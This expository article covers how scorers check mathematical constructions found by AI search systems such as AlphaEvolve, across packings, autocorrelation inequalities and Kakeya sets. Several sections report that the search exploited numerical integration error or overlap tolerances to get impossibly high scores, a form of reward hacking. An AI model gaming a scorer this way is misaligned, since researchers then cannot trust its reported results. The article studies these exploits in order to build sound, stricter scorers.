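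The calculation also shows why the u vectors are tilted. If they pointed along the coordinate axes, the first of these inner products could reach 1 + √2, about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap. Tilting the vectors keeps every entry at 2/3 or below.

An 80-digit scorer can't replace this argument, because it has to truncate √2 and may report a tiny overlap or gap for pairs that touch exactly.

### Interval arithmetic for near misses

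When an arrangement has no neat coordinates but does have some slack, interval arithmetic can prove it valid. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. After every operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. If the condition is an upper limit and the upper bound meets it, the true value does too.

Takhanov and Yun used error bounds of this kind in dimensions 26 to 31. They started from known arrangements made of two blocks that don't touch each other. The inner product of any two distinct points, scaled to length 1, must be at most 0.5, but between these blocks it was at most about 0.408. They rotated one block rigidly, which used up most of this slack but made room for two more points in each of dimensions 26, 27 and 28, and one more in dimension 29.

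In dimension 26, the largest inner product between the blocks is now about 0.49999998. This is below 0.5 by nearly 2 × 10^−8, which is far larger than the rounding error in a careful calculation.

Interval arithmetic would fail on pairs inside a block that touch exactly, because the interval for their inner product would always extend slightly past 0.5. Takhanov and Yun didn't need it within blocks, because rotating a block doesn't change the inner products inside it, so the original exact argument still applies.

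Yang and colleagues used several of these methods on arrangements that an AI system called Qiushi Engine had found in nineteen different dimensions. They checked most of the arrangements with exact integer or rational arithmetic, and used intervals to finish the proof in dimension 25. The new bound there is 197,580, only one more than the previous record, so a single undetected overlap could erase the improvement.

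Comparing every pair of vectors becomes impractical for large arrangements. According to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), the starting arrangement in dimension 48 has 52,416,000 vectors, which makes about 1.4 quadrillion pairs. Mathematicians instead use algebraic structure to rule out overlaps in whole families of pairs at once.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

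Packing problems have a more tempting loophole. In one that AlphaEvolve worked on, the aim is to place 26 circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size but may not overlap or cross the square's edges.

In this problem, overlaps directly raise the score. Suppose the scorer ignores overlaps up to some tolerance t, both between circles and at the edges. Adding t/2 to every radius in a valid packing creates no overlap greater than t, so the scorer accepts the result, and the sum of the 26 radii rises by 13t. A tolerance of one millionth therefore adds 0.000013 to the score. Any ordinary optimiser that increases the radii will produce this gain.

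Whether rounding error and tolerance matter depends on how close the competing results are. Bianchi and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with a total of 2.635983085 for 26 circles. By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems, but not on this one, which suggests little room for improvement.

They did improve the best total for 21 circles in a rectangle whose width and height add up to at most 2, from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255, a gain of about 1.2 × 10^−7. Inflating the circles as before and then shrinking the whole figure to fit the limit on width and height adds about 8t to the total, so a tolerance of 1.5 × 10^−8 would be enough to fake this improvement. The published rules allow no overlap, so there is no reason to think the improvement is fake, but a scorer has to be very strict to verify gains this small. EinsteinArena also requires a new leader to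 win by a minimum margin, which keeps floating-point discrepancies from changing the top position.

Reporting too few digits can make identical results look different. *GigaEvo* reports a total of 2.636 for the 26 circles and describes it as slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.635. But 2.635983085 becomes 2.636 when rounded to three decimals and 2.635 when truncated, so the two systems may have found the same packing.

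Open-source systems including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed AlphaEvolve. To compare packing totals from any of these systems, you need each total to at least seven or eight decimal places and the tolerance used, and preferably the strictly valid total. Without these, a system with a looser scorer can look like a better optimiser.

Georgiev and colleagues expect AlphaEvolve's new records to be improved further, through traditional numerical methods, better prompts or both. They note that some of the results announced in the white paper had already been improved.

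### Repairing a packing

Packings are much easier to repair than kissing arrangements because you can shrink overlapping circles and accept a slightly smaller sum of radii. The spheres in a kissing problem must all stay the same size as the central one.

If no circle overlaps another or crosses an edge by more than 10^−9, subtracting 2 × 10^−9 from every radius, then rounding the centres to 12 decimals and the radii down to 12 decimals, makes the packing valid. The smaller radii leave more than enough room to remove the overlaps and edge crossings despite the rounding. For 26 circles, this lowers the sum of the radii by about 5 × 10^−8, a change in the eighth decimal place.

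Every coordinate is now a finite decimal, and therefore a rational number, so a program can check the packing exactly. For circles with centres (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) and radii r1 and r2, it tests whether

(x1 − x2)² + (y1 − y2)² ≥ (r1 + r2)².

Squaring avoids the square root in the distance formula, so both sides are rational. A computer can check all 325 pairs of circles and make the 104 comparisons with the edges almost instantly. Since a strict total takes so little computation, there is little reason to publish only a tolerant one.

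Building the repair into the scorer is better still. For each pair of circles, the scorer can divide the distance between the centres by the sum of the radii. For each circle, it can divide the distance from the centre to the nearest edge by the radius. If the smallest of these ratios is below 1, the scorer multiplies every radius by that ratio before adding them up. The scored packing then has no overlaps, apart from arithmetic errors, and making the circles too big does not raise a candidate program's score. The score also changes smoothly enough to guide the search.

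Two convex polygons don't overlap if you can draw a line with one on each side, and a program can test this exactly if all the corners have rational coordinates. A regular hexagon can't have all its corners at rational points, because its coordinates involve √3, so checking a packing of hexagons takes one more step. You can draw a slightly larger polygon with rational corners around each hexagon and check that these larger polygons fit. If they do, so do the hexagons inside them.

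Some geometry problems have no constraint to violate, so there is no tolerance to exploit. In one on EinsteinArena, the goal is to place 16 points in the plane so that the ratio of the largest distance between two points to the smallest is as small as possible. Any 16 different points are a valid solution, and rounding affects only the last few digits of the score, which is the square of the ratio. The record fell from 12.889266 to 12.889230.

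The problem of touching cylinders is at the other extreme because touching requires a distance to be exactly right. Shrinking a cylinder breaks the contact, and computing an interval for the distance can prove only that it is nearly right. A proof therefore needs a theorem that guarantees an exact solution close to the approximate one.

AlphaEvolve also worked on upper bounds for how densely equal spheres can fill space. The construction is a function that must never be positive beyond a certain distance from the origin, and Georgiev and colleagues found it helpful to make the function touch zero at chosen points without crossing it. At such a point, even a tiny rounding error can make a zero value come out positive or hide a value that is positive, so the scorer had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic. AlphaEvolve matched an older set of bounds to four digits in low dimensions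 and improved on them in higher ones, but did not beat the best known bounds.

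## Inequalities about functions: scores that exploited numerical error

A scorer can check all of a packing because a packing is a finite list of numbers. A function has a value at every point on a line, so a scorer that samples it at a thousand points misses whatever happens between them. This caused trouble on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve.

The autocorrelation of a nonnegative function f at shift t is ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, the area under the product of f and a copy of f shifted sideways by t. The problem is to make the smallest autocorrelation over all shifts from 0 to 1 as large as possible relative to the square of the area under f. For example, a function equal to 1 on an interval of length 2 and 0 elsewhere has area 2, and its smallest autocorrelation over these shifts is 1, at t = 1, so its ratio is 1/4. Barnard and Steinerberger found a function that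 reaches 0.37 and proved that no function can exceed 0.411.

The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scorer estimated the areas by numerical integration. The search always found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. The team hadn't yet thought of search mode, so each call to the language model produced only one function, and the scorer also tried thousands of simple variations on it. They now attribute the poor results to their own inexperience.

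### Spikes at the sample points

Georgiev and colleagues don't describe the winning functions, but a simple example shows how such an exploit can work. The midpoint rule estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 by dividing the interval into equal parts and averaging the function's values at their midpoints. With ten parts, the midpoints are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

A function could equal 1,000 on an interval of width 0.001 around each sample point and 0 everywhere else. Every sample is then 1,000, so the rule gives an area of 1,000. The true area is 10, because each of the ten spikes has area 1.

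Using 100 sample points would catch this function, but it would miss one with 100 narrower spikes. As long as the program can choose any function and has access to the sample points or can predict them, a finer grid only changes which function scores highest.

Ratios are a little harder to exploit, because errors in the numerator and denominator can cancel. But suppose 20 such spikes stand 0.1 apart between 0 and 2, and the scorer computes the autocorrelation only at shifts that are multiples of 0.1. The spikes line up at those shifts, so the computed autocorrelation never drops below 1,000,000. If the scorer calculates the total area accurately, it gets 20, and the score is 1,000,000/400 = 2,500, although no function can truly score above 0.411. The true ratio is 0, because no spikes overlap at a shift of 0.05.

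If the scorer instead uses the same sample points for the total area, it gets 2,000, and the score drops to 1/4. That is the correct score for a different function, the one that stays at 1,000 from 0 to 2. So one way to fix the scorer is to let the program choose only the heights at the grid points, and to define the function as constant between them.

Terence Tao's account of the project, *math discovery at scale*, describes a more flexible repair. AlphaEvolve could choose its own grid, and this worked quite well as long as the score was conservative about the error the grid might cause. For the midpoint rule with N points between 0 and 1, the error is at most S/(4N) if the slope of the function never exceeds S. A conservative scorer subtracts this bound from a quantity being maximized. The spikes have vertical sides, so no value of S bounds their slope and they don't raise the score. A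 program can still raise its score harmlessly by choosing a smoother function or a finer grid.

Tao's example is the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which compares the size of a function with the size of its Fourier transform (a second function that gives the amount of each frequency in the first). Mathematicians already know that the best function is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve produced it almost immediately, probably because the language model recognised the inequality. The result is weak evidence about the search, but problems with known answers are a good way to test a scorer.

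### An exact formula for step functions

Georgiev and colleagues used the step-function repair on a related problem, the first autocorrelation inequality. Here f is a non-negative function on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and its autoconvolution is ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx. If f has total area 1, it describes the distribution of a random number, and the autoconvolution describes the distribution of the sum of two such numbers drawn independently. The goal is to make the peak of that second distribution as low as possible. The problem comes from the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of integers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

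Cut the interval into n equal steps, and let f have height a_i on step i. The autoconvolution of two steps of equal width is a tent, which rises in a straight line to a point and falls in a straight line back to zero. The tents from all the pairs of steps have their corners on the same evenly spaced grid, so their sum is a straight line between grid points, and its maximum must be at a grid point. The ratio of the peak to the square of the total area is therefore exactly

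2n · max_k Σ_i a_i a_(k−i) / (Σ_i a_i)².

If all the heights are equal, the largest sum has n terms and the ratio is 2n · n/n² = 2. Two steps of heights 2 and 1 do better. Their products add up to 4 at the first grid point, 2 + 2 = 4 at the second and 1 at the third, so the ratio is 4 · 4/9, or about 1.78. A single spike, with one nonzero height out of n, has a true ratio of 2n, which is a very poor score.

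The formula has no integration error, and with whole-number heights a computer can evaluate it without rounding. Even ordinary floating-point arithmetic adds little rounding error, because the terms are all non-negative and so don't cancel. With 50,000 steps, the sums should still be right to about 11 digits. Other systems, including *EvoDuet* (2026), now score the problem the same way.

### The first inequality and Davis's study

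Let C be the lowest value that the ratio can reach or approach. The ratio for any step function is an upper bound on C. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives a ratio of π/2, about 1.571. Mathematicians once conjectured that this was the lowest possible, but a step function with ten steps can give a lower ratio. In *Improved bounds on the supremum of autoconvolutions*, Matolcsi and Vinuesa (2009) lowered the bound to 1.50992 with a method that repeatedly picks a promising direction of change and moves the best distance along it.

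In the white paper, AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053 using a step function with 600 steps. Georgiev and colleagues later told AlphaEvolve about Matolcsi and Vinuesa's method, and the search programs it then evolved reached 1.5032. A few dollars' worth of runs with a cheap model also beat the old record on this fairly easy problem.

Damek Davis, an optimisation researcher, wanted to know whether problems like this one are hard. In *Is AlphaEvolve problem B.1 hard?* he tried to beat AlphaEvolve's figure of 1.5053 for the first autocorrelation inequality. According to Georgiev and colleagues, he compared optimisation methods very thoroughly and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's results. They suggest that the best functions may be too irregular for standard methods to find, and cite his study as an example of how much effort AlphaEvolve can save.

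This is decent evidence, since Davis had no reason to make a weak attempt. But it is one person's attempt over a short period, posted in May 2025, within weeks of the white paper. Better functions did exist. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) refined AlphaEvolve's function to get 1.50314, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reached 1.50286 using a function with 30,000 steps. Both also used language models, so they don't show whether an ordinary optimiser could have done the same.

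We can't learn much about the true value of C from these improvements without a lower bound as well. Matolcsi and Vinuesa had a numerical estimate of 1.276 for the lower bound but didn't claim it as a theorem. They said they could make it rigorous by controlling the discretisation error, but that writing this up was "simply not worth the effort" for such a small gain. Cloninger and Steinerberger proved a lower bound of 1.28 in 2017.

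More recently, *Dual-Agent Convex Relaxation* raised the lower bound to 1.2937. One AI agent proposed extra constraints for an easier version of the problem, whose answer is at most C, and another checked that each constraint was valid. The final bound rests on a certificate checked in interval arithmetic. C now lies between 1.2937 and 1.50286, a gap of about 0.21. Together, the step functions found since 2009 have lowered the upper bound by 0.007.

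The gap is much smaller for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a related question where step functions also give upper bounds. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and *Dual-Agent Convex Relaxation* raised the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912.

### An absolute value in the wrong place

A scorer can use an exact formula and still measure the wrong quantity. In a variant of the first inequality, f may take negative values, and so may its autoconvolution. The white paper stated the problem using the maximum of the autoconvolution's absolute value, so a deep trough counts as much as a high peak. But *ThetaEvolve* points out that AlphaEvolve's scorer took the absolute value of the maximum instead.

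For a function with two steps of heights 3 and −2, the autoconvolution has values proportional to 9, −12 and 4 at the grid points. The scorer's formula uses the maximum, 9, and gives 36, while the stated inequality uses the largest absolute value, 12, and gives 48. Lower scores are better, so the scorer rated this function too favorably. The outer absolute value in the scorer's formula has no effect, because the total area under an autoconvolution is a square, so the autoconvolution's maximum is never negative.

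The white paper reported an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557. When *ThetaEvolve* applied the formula for the stated inequality to the two step functions behind these numbers, both scored substantially worse. AlphaEvolve did improve on the old record, but both results were for a different problem from the one stated in the text. Georgiev and colleagues now list the two versions separately. The bound of 1.4557 applies to the version without the inner absolute value. For the version with it, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 1.4993 to 1.4688.

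### How flat an autoconvolution can be

The second autocorrelation inequality asks how closely an autoconvolution can resemble a flat plateau with vertical sides. If F is the autoconvolution of a non-negative function f, the score is

∫ F² / (∫ F · max F).

This ratio is at most 1, because F² is never more than F times its maximum. It would equal 1 only if F jumped between zero and its maximum, which a continuous function can't do. For years, nobody knew whether functions could come arbitrarily close to 1.

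*An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (Boyer and Li, 2025) gives the exact formula for step functions. F is again a straight line between grid points, and if it goes from u to v, the average of its square over that interval is (u² + uv + v²)/3. A scorer that just adds the squares at the grid points would be easy to write but seriously wrong. For example, if f is a single step of width and height 1, F is a tent with values 0, 1 and 0 at the grid points. Adding the squares gives a perfect score of 1, while the true ratio is 2/3.

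They recomputed the two earlier records with this formula and confirmed both, including AlphaEvolve's 0.8962. Their own function scores 0.901564. They had found it without a language model in November 2024, half a year before the white paper. They started with 23 steps and made random changes, keeping the best. Then they twice split every step into five and improved the result by following the slope of the score, which brought the function to 575 steps. At a referee's suggestion, they multiplied the heights by 2^24 and rounded them to whole numbers, so the final score is an exact fraction.

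AlphaEvolve's 0.8962 came from a quick experiment. When Georgiev and colleagues saw Boyer and Li's result, they let the search run longer. Within a few hours it had also settled on gradient-based methods, and several hours later it reached 0.961 using a step function with 50,000 steps. Between AlphaEvolve's two results, Jaech and Joseph had reached 0.941 with 2,399 steps in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality* (2025). *ImprovEvolve* (2026) then slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's 0.961 by evolving one function that improves a solution and another that perturbs it, and having a person edit the resulting program.

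The table gives selected records from a list in Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*.

| Date | Construction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa, 20 steps | 0.88923 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 50 steps | 0.89620 |
| June 2025 | Boyer and Li, 575 steps | 0.90156 |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph, 2,399 steps | 0.94136 |
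| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 50,000 steps | 0.96100 |
| February 2026 | *ImprovEvolve* | 0.96258 |
| July 2026 | ClaudeExplorer, on EinsteinArena | 0.96359 |
| November 2026 | MLAI-Yonsei, on EinsteinArena | 0.96366 |

Crmarić and colleagues proved that the limit is exactly 1, so step functions can come as close to a perfect score as you like. Matolcsi and Vinuesa had tentatively conjectured that the limit was below 1, and the last few rows might suggest a value around 0.965.

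Their idea is to give F many separate plateaus of nearly equal height that together hold almost all of its area. A small case shows how uneven pieces can combine into flat ones. Let f have a step of height 1, then after a long gap two steps of height 1/2, then after another gap of the right length three steps of heights 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. In the autoconvolution, the products of the one-step and three-step pieces land in the same place as the two-step piece times itself. At the grid points there, they add up to

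2 · (3/8, 1/4, 3/8) + (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) = (1, 1, 1),

which is a plateau. This small function scores only about 0.69, because the plateaus are short and have sloping sides, and because some other products don't add up to anything flat. The full construction uses longer plateaus and vastly more of them, until the slopes and leftovers account for a negligible share of the area.

The paper's explicit recipe needs more than 10^(10^26) steps to guarantee a score above 0.99. Far shorter functions may well do as well, but a numerical search would never have found this recipe. The authors found the proof in a series of chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT models between June and November 2026, then simplified it. They also had the theorem verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AlphaEvolve's 0.961 is still a correct lower bound, but the exact value is now known.

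### A fast scorer and a slow one

Step functions don't suit the problem of finding a symmetric function that, like its Fourier transform, is negative only within a small region. Both the function and its transform must be negative at 0, and each has a smallest distance from 0 beyond which it is never negative. An uncertainty principle implies that the product of these two distances can't fall below some positive constant, and every valid function gives an upper bound on that constant.

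AlphaEvolve searched among functions that equal their own Fourier transform, each a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve. The bell curve is always positive, so the scorer only had to find the last place where the polynomial changes sign. The score was better when this place was closer to 0.

Rounding can hide a sign change. The polynomial x² − 2x + (1 − 10^−17) is negative on an interval around x = 1 about 6 billionths wide. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the constant to 1, which leaves (x − 1)², which is never negative. If the last sign change were hidden this way, the scorer would report an earlier one and give the candidate a better score than it deserves. As with the sphere-packing bounds, the risk is greatest at double roots, where the function touches zero without crossing it. In one version of the experiment, AlphaEvolve chose the positions of these roots.

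Georgiev and colleagues therefore tried a fast scorer in floating-point arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and a slower, more reliable one in rational arithmetic. Fractions avoid rounding, but their numerators and denominators keep getting longer, which slows the search. A natural compromise is to score every candidate with the fast code and recheck the leaders with the slow code. The rechecks should happen during the run, because if only the final winner is rechecked, the search may have spent hours refining a spurious solution.

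In the white paper, AlphaEvolve combined three standard polynomials to get a bound of 0.3521. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) repeats the white paper's figure of 0.3523 for the best earlier bound. But Cohn and Gonçalves had already reached 0.32831 in a 2019 paper, so AlphaEvolve improved an older construction but did not beat the record. Georgiev and colleagues later lowered their bound to 0.321591 using the double-root approach. That beats 0.32831 but not the 0.3102 that Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced in unpublished work.

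### Polynomials sampled around a circle

The gaps between sample points also matter for flat polynomials. Each coefficient of such a polynomial p is 1 or −1, and the aim is to keep |p(z)| as close to constant as possible on the complex unit circle. AlphaEvolve tried to make the smallest value of |p(z)| on the circle large, or the largest value small, relative to √(n + 1), where n is the degree.

The scorer measured |p(z)| at evenly spaced points on the circle. Like a tolerance for overlapping circles, any sampling error favours the candidate, because the sampled minimum can't be below the true minimum and the sampled maximum can't be above the true maximum. For p(z) = 1 + z and three sample points starting at z = 1, |p(z)| is 2, 1 and 1, so the minimum appears to be 1. The true minimum is 0, at z = −1, which isn't sampled.

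Georgiev and colleagues used a mesh coarse enough to keep the search fast, then re-evaluated the finished polynomials on finer ones. If the score barely changes on a much finer mesh, it is probably right. A classical inequality of Sergei Bernstein would turn this check into a proof with little extra work. It says that the slope of a polynomial of degree n on the circle is at most n times the polynomial's largest value there, so the polynomial can't change much between neighbouring points. For degree 100 and 100,000 sample points, the true maximum can exceed the sampled one by only about 0.3%.

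AlphaEvolve's polynomials looked comparable to those in earlier work up to about degree 40, and got worse beyond that. The standard was hard to meet, because Andrew Odlyzko's earlier calculations had used 30 years of processor time on degrees up to about 100.

### Measuring an area in two ways

The Kakeya needle problem comes from the question of how small an area you need to turn a needle around in the plane. In the version AlphaEvolve worked on, there are n thin triangles, each with a slightly different slant, and you slide them sideways so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible together. The scorer had to measure that area.

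The team calculated this area with shapely, a geometry library that works from the corners of the shapes. They also validated the results with separate code that checks what share of many random or evenly spaced points falls inside a triangle. The two methods go wrong in different ways. For instance, nearly parallel edges might trigger an error in shapely, but the point count would be unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

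Point counting is too imprecise to confirm a small improvement. With a million random points, an estimate of an area near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.0004. This didn't matter much for triangles, because shapely computed the area precisely and the points were needed only to detect large errors. AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by Uri Keich within five to ten rounds of evolution, or one to two hours, but the arrangements it found have no visible pattern.

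For the three-dimensional version, the scorer estimated volume from random points, so the search could favor a candidate whose volume looked too small by chance, even if no candidate exploited the scorer. If 10,000 candidates had the same true volume and the scorer drew new points for each, the lowest estimate would be almost four standard errors too small, and the search would keep that candidate. Measuring the winner again with fresh points can correct for this. Georgiev and colleagues report smaller volumes than Keich's for values up to 64 of the parameter that sets the number of slants in each direction, and they describe the sampling as dense enough for their purposes.

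### A legitimate spike

Georgiev and colleagues said that if they returned to the problem where their search had exploited numerical error, they would use search mode and step functions of limited height. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (Chen and Gu, 2026) has since gone further with a different approach. It gives a function whose autocorrelation ratio is at least 0.41037 at every shift from 0 to 1, and a family of similar functions that raises the bound to 0.4103779. The previous certified bound was 0.39921. No function can exceed 0.410767, so the remaining gap is less than 0.0004.

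Their function contains the kind of spike that causes errors in numerical integration. The spike is 10^−10 wide and more than 6 billion high, and it holds about 40% of the total area. The rest of the function is a smooth ramp followed by a plateau. At small shifts, the ramp and plateau overlap with themselves, and at larger shifts, the spike overlaps with the plateau. A limit on step height would have excluded the functions that exploited numerical error, but it would also have excluded this one.

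Chen and Gu could allow the spike because they did not use sampling. They first treated the spike as a single point with weight, which makes the autocorrelation a polynomial on each of four ranges of t. You can prove that a polynomial is non-negative on an interval by rewriting it as a sum of terms that are obviously non-negative there. For example, 1 − 2s + 2s² equals (1 − s)² + s². If the rewriting produces a negative coefficient, you cut the interval in half and try again on each piece. Twenty pieces were enough here, all with exact fractions.

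A second program, which counted the roots of the polynomials exactly, gave the same result. Chen and Gu also showed that replacing the weighted point with a narrow spike, and lengthening the plateau by the spike's width, never lowers the autocorrelation below the level they proved. They verified the bound for the explicit function in Lean.

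## Kakeya sets, Nikodym sets and a polynomial inequality: from tested cases to proofs

A construction that works for every prime tested could still fail for a larger one, because nothing links one prime to the next in the way that a limit on a function's slope controls its values between sample points. Georgiev and colleagues faced this problem with Kakeya sets, and in one case they went from a construction that scored well to a proof that a computer could check.

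### Lines in every direction

The setting is the same as for cap sets, except that arithmetic can wrap around at any prime p, not just 3. Adding the same nonzero step to a point over and over leads back to that point after p additions. The p points visited form a line, and the step determines its direction.

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. For a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The problem is to make these sets as small as possible, which is a finite analogue of the Kakeya needle problem.

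For p = 3, the plane has nine points and four directions. The lines x = 0, y = 0 and y = x all pass through (0,0) and together contain seven points. These seven points also include a line in the fourth direction, y = 2x + 1, which consists of (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2). They therefore form a Kakeya set, and seven is the smallest possible size for one in this plane.

A Nikodym set can be smaller. Every point outside the four-point cap set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) is on a line whose other two points are in the set. For instance, (0,2) is on a line with (0,0) and (0,1). The cap set is not yet a Nikodym set, because each of its own points must be on a complete line inside the set, and a cap set contains no complete line. Adding (2,2) creates two complete lines that together cover all five points, so the five points form a Nikodym set.

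For large p, the smallest Kakeya set takes up about half the plane, while a Nikodym set must contain nearly all of it. Their order by size is reversed at p = 3, which is a good reason to test constructions on large primes.

### What the average score measured

Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode, in which one program has to build a set for every prime p. The scorer ran each program on many large primes, scaled the set sizes to make them comparable across primes, and averaged them.

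A computer can check the Kakeya condition exactly for a single prime. In three dimensions with p = 13, there are 183 directions with 169 parallel lines in each, so the computer needs to check at most about 31,000 lines.

A short program that does well on a wide range of primes probably uses a general rule, since it can't easily handle each prime separately. But the program could rely on a property that the tested primes happen to share, and even a correct rule doesn't by itself give a formula for the size of the sets it produces.

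### Dimension 3: from a program to a Lean proof

AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in three dimensions. One of them works for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0. For p = 5, S is {0, 1, 4}. Let g = (p − 1)/4. The set consists of

- all points (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both in S,
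- all points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S,
- all points (0, y, 0).

You can prove that it contains a line in every direction by completing the square. Take a direction (1, a, b) and start at (0, y₀, z₀). After t steps, the two expressions in the first condition are

t² + (a + b)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g) and t² + (a − b)t + (y₀ − z₀ + g).

We can choose y₀ and z₀ so that the constants in brackets are ((a + b)/2)² and ((a − b)/2)². Both expressions are then perfect squares for every t, so the whole line is in the set. The same method gives a line in direction (0, a, 1) in the second part. The third part is a line in the remaining direction, (0, 1, 0).

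Counting the points is harder. The first part has p(p + 1)²/4 points, and the others add points only in the plane x = 0. The second part covers about half of that plane, but roughly a quarter of its points are already in the first part, since this requires each of two numbers to be a square and about half of all numbers are. That leaves about 3p²/8 new points, for a total of roughly p³/4 + 7p²/8. An exact count requires knowing how often the three numbers are squares at the same time.

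Georgiev and colleagues gave programs like this one to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical arguments in ordinary language, and asked for a formula with a proof. The resulting bound says that the smallest Kakeya set in three dimensions has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes with remainder 1. This gives 53 points for p = 5 and 697 for p = 13, and counting the points of the set directly gives the same numbers.

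The team compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes of the constructed sets for several primes. They say that a match gave them "some confidence" in the proof, which is about as much as it justifies. Deep Think was supposed to derive the formula from the construction, so a bad mistake would probably have produced a wrong number, but a proof can skip a step and still end with the right formula.

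In one instance, the researchers made sure the argument was correct by passing it to AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, which turned it into a proof in Lean. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust AlphaProof. Someone still has to read the statement that Lean verified, because it could leave out a condition, just as a scorer can leave out a test.

On the Lean community's chat forum, Kim Morrison noticed that many steps in the Lean proof looked redundant. Eric Wieser replied that, as he understood it, the aim was to make sure the argument was correct, not to explain it to people, so nobody had tidied it up.

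The mathematical gain is small. Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already proved an upper bound of p³/4 + 7p²/8 plus an error of at most a constant times p, and the new construction improves only that last term. The best lower bound is about p³/4 + p²/4 for large p, so the correct coefficient of p² could be anywhere between 1/4 and 7/8.

### Why the formal route failed in dimension 4

AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, again for primes with remainder 1.

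| Dimension | Bound on the smallest Kakeya set | How the team checked the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | computed sizes, and Lean in one instance |
| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + an error of order p^1.5 | by hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 + an error of order p^2.5 | by hand |

In dimension 4, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, curves given by equations such as y² = x³ + x. The number of solutions of such an equation modulo p stays fairly close to p but varies irregularly. The equation above has 3 solutions modulo 5, 19 modulo 13 and 15 modulo 17. If the size of a set depends on numbers like these, no polynomial in p can give it exactly.

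This ruled out both of the earlier checks. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, which needs the relevant theory to be in Lean's library already. The team also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. An error "of order p^1.5" may be any fixed multiple of p^1.5, so a few computed sizes can't disprove the claim. Georgiev and colleagues therefore verified the proof themselves, and did the same in dimension 5.

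Dimension 4 also shows the danger of fitting a formula to the scores. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so in dimension 3 the sizes for four primes would have determined the right formula, and a fifth prime would have agreed with it. But the fit would have worked only because the size is a polynomial in p, and you can't tell from the scores whether it is.

The four-dimensional construction turned out to be nearly the same as Bukh and Chao's. Up to a change of variables, the two differ only inside a three-dimensional subspace, where they are still fairly similar. The team hadn't explicitly given AlphaEvolve Bukh and Chao's paper. In both dimensions the two leading terms match theirs, and any gain is in the lower-order terms, which Bukh and Chao hadn't tried to optimise.

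### From eight surfaces to random quadratics

Nikodym sets needed more human work. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed deleting the surfaces z = xⁱy, for nonzero integers i from −4 to 4, from the whole space. Each of these eight surfaces has about p² points, so the construction suggested a Nikodym set of about p³ − 8p² points.

Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, reports that Deep Think then replaced the 4 with a number that can grow with p and arrived at about p³ − 2p² log p, where log is the natural logarithm. This is better for large p, because log p eventually exceeds any fixed number. But log p grows slowly, only doubling between p = 100 and p = 10,000, so an average over test primes is a poor guide to whether the number of deleted surfaces should keep growing. Deep Think's output included a statement that its argument was only heuristic.

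When the mathematicians read the argument, they saw that they could prove the same bound by deleting points at random. If they delete each point with probability c·log p / p, the p − 1 other points of a given line all remain with probability about p^(−c). In dimension d, each point lies on about p^(d−1) lines, so if c is less than d − 1, almost certainly every point has at least one line through it whose other points all remain. The remaining set has about p^d − c·p^(d−1)·log p points. In three dimensions c can be almost 2, which gives a rigorous proof of Deep Think's bound.

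They then looked for a better choice of points to delete than a random one. If you delete p^(d−1) points at random, a given line avoids them all with probability about 1/e, or 0.37. If you instead delete a surface of the same size defined by a quadratic equation, the probability is about 1/2, because a quadratic equation modulo p has no solution about half the time. The probability is lower for higher degrees, at about 1/3 for a cubic and near 1/e for larger degrees. So quadratic surfaces let you delete the most points while leaving enough lines that avoid them. In three dimensions, this reasoning predicts a Nikodym set of about p³ − 2.89p² log p points.

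The prediction has a gap. Nearly every line through a point on one of the deleted surfaces hits that surface again, since a quadratic equation that has one solution usually has a second. Deep Think found this flaw when the team asked it to reproduce the argument, and it suggested that the method could handle no more than two surfaces.

Tao got around the problem without AI tools. He put back a small random share of the deleted points, which restored enough lines through the points on the surfaces. He also allowed the construction to fail at a few points, and fixed each one by adding a nearly complete line through it. Standard estimates for the number of points on intersecting surfaces were still too inaccurate, so he stopped deleting surfaces while a typical point had slightly more than p usable lines, and deleted random points from there on.

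This compromise gives a Nikodym set of about

p^d − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1)·p^(d−1)·log p

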